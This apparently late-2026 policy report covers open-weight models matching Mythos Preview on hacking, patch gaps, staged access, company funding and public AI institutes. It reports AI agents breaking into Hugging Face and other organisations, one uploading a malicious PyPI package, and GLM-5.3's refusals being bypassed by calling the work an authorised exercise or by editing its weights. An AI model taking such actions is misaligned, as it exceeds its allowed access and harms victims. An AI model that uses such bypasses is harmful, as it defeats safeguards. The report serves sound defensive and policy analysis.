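### Did an open-weight model catch up?

The buffer would end when anyone could download an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models usually take to catch up. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.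 For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

These lags can be added to the date Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The last row gives Anthropic's forecast of when "many other AI companies" would have such models, counted from 2 June.

| Basis | Lag | Expected arrival |
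|---|---|---|
| AISI's 2026 estimate | 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| AISI's 2025 estimate | 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
| Anthropic's forecast | 6 to 12 months | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 |

AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of when open models would match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. The first candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell well short. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own commands on the target.

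Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. Outsiders could therefore download it from about 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

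Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against its own model, Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos in 6% and Kimi K3 in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic's account of the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

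The answer is less certain on broader measures. CAISI estimated in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier. Four months before mid-August is mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Barry's comparison for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February. So an open model had roughly caught up at writing attacks within AISI's window, but may still have been weaker at other parts of hacking. Anthropic sells closed models, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free one, but its findings broadly matched the US government's.

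A model slightly weaker than Mythos Preview can still be enough for criminals, particularly if it seldom refuses to help. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. It cooperated 64% of the time when testers described the same work as an authorised exercise, and every time after they altered its weights to weaken its refusals. In another test, a researcher gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack in eight hours. The attack cost $20.40 to develop and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time.

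### A repair has to reach the hospital

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Open-source developers often publish corrected code before they send users the update, so attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw while users are still exposed. Lee (2026) tested this with Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. For six releases, GLM-5.3 used fixes that users had not yet received to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

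In April, Chmura (2026) had predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase. The Firefox test shows that such attacks had become cheap, but it does not show that criminals were carrying out more of them.

Suppose a company that makes hospital software joined Glasswing on 2 June, and the model found a serious flaw that day in an open-source component of the company's product. The quick repair takes two weeks, the average Anthropic reported. The slow one takes 90 days, the time the software industry conventionally allows between discovering a flaw and publishing it. The other delays in the table are invented.

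| Step | Quick repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the flaw | 2 June | 2 June |
| The company confirms it and tells the maintainers | 9 June | 9 June |
| The maintainers publish a fix | 23 June | 31 August |
| The company adds the fix to its product | 7 July | 14 September |
| The hospital installs the update | 4 August | 12 October |
| Compared with GLM-5.3's release on about 28 August | 24 days before | 45 days after |

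Nobody in the slow case breaks the industry's convention, yet the hospital is exposed for more than six weeks after the release. For most of that time, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Even the quick repair could miss the release date if the hospital had to wait for the company's next product update or for permission to restart a ward's equipment.

A hospital that can't install a fix in time can still make an attack harder. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second login step and detailed logs, because these help whichever flaw an attacker uses. The advice is old, and a hospital can follow it without access to any AI model.

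### How OpenAI and Google staged access

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's abilities. Astra's rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to open the model to paying customers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to widen defenders' access through its Daybreak programme. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

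OpenAI's method lets the public use Astra for everything else, but the buffer depends on refusals that a determined attacker can test repeatedly. Under Anthropic's method, an attacker would have had to steal the weights or gain access through a partner.

If open-weight models also trail Astra by four to seven months, one would match it between 3 January and 3 April 2027. Defenders would then have to find and fix flaws that Mythos Preview missed, while many were still working through those it found.

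Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Companies also restrict launches because they are short of computing power or want to fix bugs, so a restricted launch alone is weak evidence of an effort to help defenders. Defenders benefit only if the company gives access to people who maintain important software, and gives it early enough for them to repair that software. Z.ai's two weeks were very short by that standard, because maintainers need about that long to write one serious patch, which leaves hospitals no time to install it.

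### When did the victims find out?

Access decisions help defenders prepare for possible attacks, but victims who have already been attacked need prompt notice. The table covers the break-ins that four developers disclosed in 2026. It combines KTVU's chronology with dates from OpenAI's technical report and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). "No date" means that these accounts give none.

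| Developer and victims | Break-in | Discovery | Notice to victims | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed it within days; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Review of 141,000 test runs; no date | No date | 30 July |
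| Meta: one company | No date | No date | No date | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | No date | No date | 18 September |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Until OpenAI did so, Hugging Face presumably had to consider that the intruder might be a criminal who could sell what had been taken. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents sooner, Hugging Face could have asked for their logs and seen exactly what they had accessed.

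Google's disclosure came at least 110 days after the break-ins. In two of the three cases, Gemini had used passwords or other credentials that it found in a public code repository, where anyone could have found them. Those companies needed to know immediately so they could replace the credentials. If Google told them only when it told the public, criminals could have used the same credentials all summer. In the third case, Gemini guessed the passwords, so that company needed to choose stronger ones.

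Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The owners of those systems could have removed it and checked for damage as soon as they heard about it.

Earlier warnings could also have helped other developers. Meta and Anthropic both blamed misconfigured tests. If a developer had discovered such a misconfiguration by June and told its competitors, OpenAI would have had a reason to check what its own agents could reach before they attacked Hugging Face in July. A general warning might not have revealed the weakness that OpenAI's agents used, but it would have taken very little effort to send.

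Public agencies may struggle to learn who attacked them. KTVU reports that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research group Transluce found that the agents' tactics matched those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A developer's own records could show whether its agents were responsible, so an agency that finds strange traffic needs a contact at each company.

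Developers have good reasons to delay a public announcement, since they need to check the facts and describing an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers. But these reasons hardly apply to a private warning to the victim, who may be the only one able to fix the flaw. California's reporting deadline, and the one New York will introduce in January, cover reports to officials, who would still have to warn the victim.

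### What restricted access costs

Glasswing gave its first partners 143 days before a roughly comparable open model appeared, and they used the time to find thousands of serious flaws. Nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed better results in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, but Anthropic also acknowledges that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. The partners therefore probably gained time mainly to find more sophisticated flaws and see how attackers could exploit them.

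The organisations with the fewest security staff were also the least likely to get access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this to argue for open release, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. A volunteer maintaining a widely used program may indeed matter more to a hospital's safety than another large bank does. But publishing the weights gives attackers the tool on the same day, and small teams are usually the slowest to respond. Giving more small teams vetted access would help them without that drawback, if someone also helps with the repairs. Anthropic has begun to support Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers sort through bug reports.

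Anthropic chose the beneficiaries itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its suppliers, were among the first. Almost anyone would have chosen them, because so many people run their software. But a water company that Anthropic overlooked had no public body to appeal to.

Governments can also interfere with that choice. The South China Morning Post reported that the June suspension of Fable 5 raised concerns about relying on American AI (*How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, 2026). A foreign hospital that uses an American model to check its systems for security flaws could lose access overnight, while attackers could keep using an open-weight model.

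Restricted access can also make people feel safer than they are. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 87 days after Anthropic forecast that many companies would have models like Mythos Preview in six to twelve months. The forecast could still prove right, since GLM-5.3 comes from only one company. But a hospital that had read the forecast in June and planned to finish its security repairs within six months would have been less than halfway through when the first such model became freely available.

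Theft could end the buffer even sooner. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview's weights in April could have started looking for flaws the same week as the partners, and the hospital would have had no warning. The June expansion let more organisations search for flaws, but it also gave intruders more places to try to misuse the model. Anthropic required each new partner to meet its security standards first, which reduces that risk but makes it harder for small organisations to join.

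## Can society's preparedness depend on the companies?

Anthropic decided which defenders could use Mythos Preview early, and no law required it to give any of them access. In a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Mengesha argues that societies need more ways to protect themselves. If institutions can't learn from failures, coordinate a response and adapt, governments have to rely on preventing every serious harm, even though prevention can't remove all the risk.

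Mengesha's first premise is that even very reliable safeguards will sometimes fail. If 100 independent attempts to cause harm each have a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. His second premise is that preparation can reduce the damage when safeguards fail. The expected damage is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, so halving either one halves the expected damage. Companies have concentrated on the probability, so the cheaper improvements left are probably in reducing the size. This reasoning doesn't apply to disasters that nobody survives, and Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best investment against those.

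His evidence comes mostly from other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health emergencies by a deadline, and nuclear regulators share a scale for rating how serious an accident is. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners of power, water and other essential systems. These arrangements settle in advance who contacts whom and what the warnings mean.

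Mengesha also cites experiments in which people could pay to avoid a shared loss, as countries could to avoid dangerous climate change. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the danger began. These experiments support his argument less well than his other examples, because his proposal would reveal how others plan to respond, not where the danger begins.

He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps.

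Suppose a developer switches off a model that 40 hospitals use to repair their software. Every hospital plans to call the same security contractor, which can help five at a time. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but if all 40 call at once, 35 will have to wait.

Companies that file good plans with the registry might get government contracts or access to public computing resources, and could lose a deposit if they didn't do what they promised. Mengesha admits that organisations might still file plans they can't carry out, or mistake filing a plan for being prepared. The registry would therefore need regular exercises. It could start with a few scenarios and willing participants, so it would be fairly cheap to try.

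### Money promised and money paid

The companies and their founders have offered to pay for some of this preparation. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation made the largest cash pledge, promising $25 billion for health and AI resilience with no deadline. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including on jobs and community programmes. By comparison, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the nonprofit paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded.

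The Foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that its cybersecurity work will give priority to important organisations that can't afford strong defences. This makes sense, because a small hospital has far less money for security than a bank.

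Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline. The fund could support nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups, or address AI's effects on work. The fund, the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together dedicate roughly a fifth of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

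A dash in the table means that the announcements give no figure for grants or payments.

| Commitment | Promised | Awarded or paid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, health and AI resilience | $25 billion, no deadline | $100 million in health grants announced in April 2026; more than $130 million in resilience grants later being finalised |
| OpenAI Foundation, community nonprofits | $100 million | $50 million in the first round; $50 million in the second, announced in October 2026 |
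| OpenAI, cyberdefence programme | $1 billion | — |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, worth about $70 billion at the end of November | None when announced; shareholders still had to approve the fund |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their wealth | Some shares already in charitable accounts |
| Anthropic, research and action on job disruption | $200 million | — |

The grants in the first row come to about $230 million, less than 1% of the $25 billion, and much of that is for curing diseases. Alzheimer's research may do a great deal of good, but it won't help a hospital survive a cyberattack. The community grants also have wider aims. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients working on community services, the arts and local journalism, who are free to choose any company's tools or none. The first round had reached 208 groups by December 2025, according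 to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

The cyberdefence money is more directly relevant. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders* reports that OpenAI announced it alongside Astra. Such a commitment could include free use of models as well as cash, but a maintainer who needs to hire someone to test repairs can't pay them with free model use.

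The founders may already have given away some of their money. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to spend the money. Those shares were worth nearly $500 million at the end of November. If he donated them, the gift equals only about 2% of the number of shares he kept after the listing, and money can stay in such accounts for years before it reaches a working charity.

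None of these announcements reports a measured gain in resilience. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also sends fellows to nonprofits through Claude Corps, with free credits and $10,000 grants for at least 400 host organisations. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* reports that 25,000 nonprofits use Claude for Nonprofits and that a Texas food bank saved money by using Claude. These figures show that people use the product, but a better measure of resilience would be how long a hospital takes to restore its records in an exercise before and after it receives a grant. Restricted access to Mythos Preview at least produced a count of repaired flaws.

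### How the help can disappear

A company is least able to help when its own model has caused the emergency. To contain an escaped agent, the company might have to switch off the model that hospitals are using to check their defences. The engineers who understand the model best would be busy investigating, and lawyers might limit what the engineers could tell people outside the company.

Parts of this happened in 2026. OpenAI reportedly moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, and Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside firms after discovering its own break-ins. Customers can also lose a model without an accident, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

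A second supplier helps a hospital if the two fail independently. If each is unavailable on 1% of days, the hospital would then lose both on about one day in 27 years. But a government order covering both companies, or a failure at a cloud provider they share, could remove both on the same day, so the hospital also needs a way to work without either model.

The money is also uncertain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the Anthropic founders' pledge at $112 billion and notes that its value depends on the share price. The seven founders held about 1.67 billion shares after the listing, so the 80% they pledged is about 1.34 billion shares. Each $10 fall in the price would reduce the pledge's value by about $13 billion. An accident serious enough to require large relief payments could easily cause such a fall, leaving less money just when people needed it.

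Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. It would have no duty to give anything away, and Anthropic could take the money back, according to Steven Dean, a law professor quoted in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026). A private foundation, by contrast, generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year.

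In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes a large non-cash expense that Anthropic reported for its charitable commitments. Future shareholders might want that money back. The founders' votes currently protect the company from investors who object to such costs, but that protection could end after most founders have left.

The OpenAI Foundation's money is harder to withdraw because the Foundation owns its shares itself and answers to state attorneys general. However, most of its wealth is in OpenAI, so the company's collapse would still wipe out much of the fund's value. The Foundation could reduce this risk by selling some shares and investing the money elsewhere, but it would then own less of the company it is supposed to control.

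Even organisations that take no money from AI companies may depend on those companies' share prices. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on AI companies going public.

Relying on one source of wealth has gone badly before. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a large charitable fund that supported work on AI safety and pandemics. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had hired people because of those promises.

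### What usage data can reveal about jobs

Companies also control much of the evidence about their effects on society, including on employment. A government planning support for workers needs to know who is losing work, where they live and whether they find other work. AI companies have useful information about what customers ask their models to do, but that is different from knowing what happens to workers.

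Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index that sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether people hand over a task or work through it with Claude. In the first edition, 43% of the conversations looked like handing over and 57% like working together. These shares do not measure how much of anyone's job AI has replaced. A manager might delegate a report she would otherwise never have written, and an employer might dismiss someone who had long worked together with the model.

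Suppose a town has 1,000 call-centre workers, and AI use for customer service there doubles in six months. One employer might keep all its staff and answer more calls. Another might dismiss 200 people. A third might dismiss nobody but stop hiring, which would most hurt young people looking for their first job. The usage records could look the same in all three cases, but the town would need a different response to each.

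| Question | Company usage data | Public statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are people giving to AI? | Detailed and available within days, for that company's customers | Partial answers from surveys |
| What could the next model do? | The company can test it before release | Nothing direct |
| Did employers cut jobs or hours? | No reliable answer | Payroll and tax records, and surveys of employers |
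| Did displaced workers find jobs, and at what pay? | No | Wage records that follow people over time |
| Which places need help? | Customers' locations, which may differ from where work disappears | Local employment and benefit records |

Public statistics have weaknesses too. The main American household survey covers about 60,000 households each month. After refusals, it might include only about a hundred people from an occupation that employs one worker in 500, which is far too few to detect a change in one town. Tax records cover nearly all employees, but they take months to appear and usually don't record a worker's occupation.

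Governments could fix much of this by adding occupation to employers' quarterly wage reports and publishing the results faster. They could also require every large AI company to supply usage figures to the national statistics office in a common format. Officials could then treat a sudden rise in call-centre work delegated to AI as an early warning, and check the wage records before deciding who needs help. A company that publishes figures voluntarily can change its categories or stop publishing whenever the results become awkward. Each company also sees only its own customers, so its data omits workers whose employers use a competitor's model.

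Broad forecasts can't replace these records. The head of the International Monetary Fund said in October that AI would improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs, according to The Straits Times. That figure combines people whose jobs improve, who need no support, with people whose jobs disappear, who may need an income immediately. If Anthropic's fund gave money directly to people harmed by AI, it too would need public records to find them.

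### Public institutes in Britain and the United States

The two institutes that tested Kimi K3, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, give governments some technical knowledge of their own. They can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they need a developer's agreement to test other models before release.

AISI began with much more money than CAISI. In 2025 AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million to get started in 2024. These figures are too old to show exactly how the two compare in late 2026.

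AISI's work also depends partly on companies. It created the Alignment Project, a research fund that makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI is giving the project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects AISI selects, and there is no evidence that it does. But if OpenAI stopped contributing, the fund would have to find another donor or support fewer researchers. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so it has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the company as well as a duty to criticise it.

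OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists what CAISI still needed in June: a permanent basis in law, enough money, competitive pay, faster hiring, access to classified computers, and experts from other agencies who know about weapons and critical infrastructure. OpenAI proposed that the most capable models should eventually need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block the release, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response.

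A serious weakness of the proposal is that a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers. Suppose the law allows eight weeks, CAISI has one team that needs six weeks for each model, and three companies submit models on the same day. The team would finish the first in time, but the other two companies could release their models without a completed evaluation. A deadline protects companies from agency delays, but Congress would need to pay for enough teams to meet it. Otherwise, companies could weaken the evaluations by persuading Congress to keep CAISI's budget small.

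A compulsory fee would make both institutes less dependent on donors and annual budget fights. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is a little over $67 billion a year, so a 0.1% fee would raise about $67 million from that company alone. Banks already pay for much of their own supervision this way. The institutes would still need a legal right to examine models, because companies could otherwise refuse them access.

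### Are public bodies too slow to manage alone?

Developers often know about a new AI ability before anyone outside the company, and they employ many of the people who understand it best. Governments can take a year to approve money that a company could spend within a week. A public body that tried to prepare for advanced AI without talking to the companies would make avoidable mistakes.

But the companies also lack information that others have. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hospital staff know which machines keep patients alive and how long the wards can work on paper, and a statistics office can track whether people are still employed. AI companies can provide technical warnings and tools, while public bodies decide which services need protection and keep enough staff to run them when those tools are unavailable.

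Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer through building codes, fire brigades and independent testing. The comparison supports public capacity more than he acknowledges. Cities pay for fire brigades and don't rely on voluntary contributions from stove makers. Insurers helped finance the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation that tests electrical products. Because they lost money when buildings burned, they had a strong interest in finding dangerous wiring, whereas an AI company that finances research into its own harms may prefer some answers to others.

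Company money can be useful if the company gives up control of it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, OpenAI gave a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for an international system that shares warnings about biological threats from AI. If all developers contributed and governments guaranteed the running costs, the system could continue even if OpenAI stopped funding it. An irrevocable gift of cash would also be more dependable than a promise of shares.

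The safest investments are useful whichever company has the best model. Cleaner indoor air and protective equipment reduce infections even if nobody knows which model helped to design the germ. Software maintainers need people to write and test repairs whichever model finds the flaws. Hospitals can rehearse working without any AI service for a day, just as they test their emergency generators. Governments can extend unemployment support before a wave of layoffs, so that officials can pay people without first proving that AI caused each job loss.

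These measures cost money even if the disaster never comes, and officials can choose the wrong ones. Officials should therefore begin with measures that also help against ordinary cyberattacks, epidemics and recessions. For example, a hospital that can restore its records within a day is better protected even against criminals who don't use AI, and it can prepare this way without any AI company's agreement.
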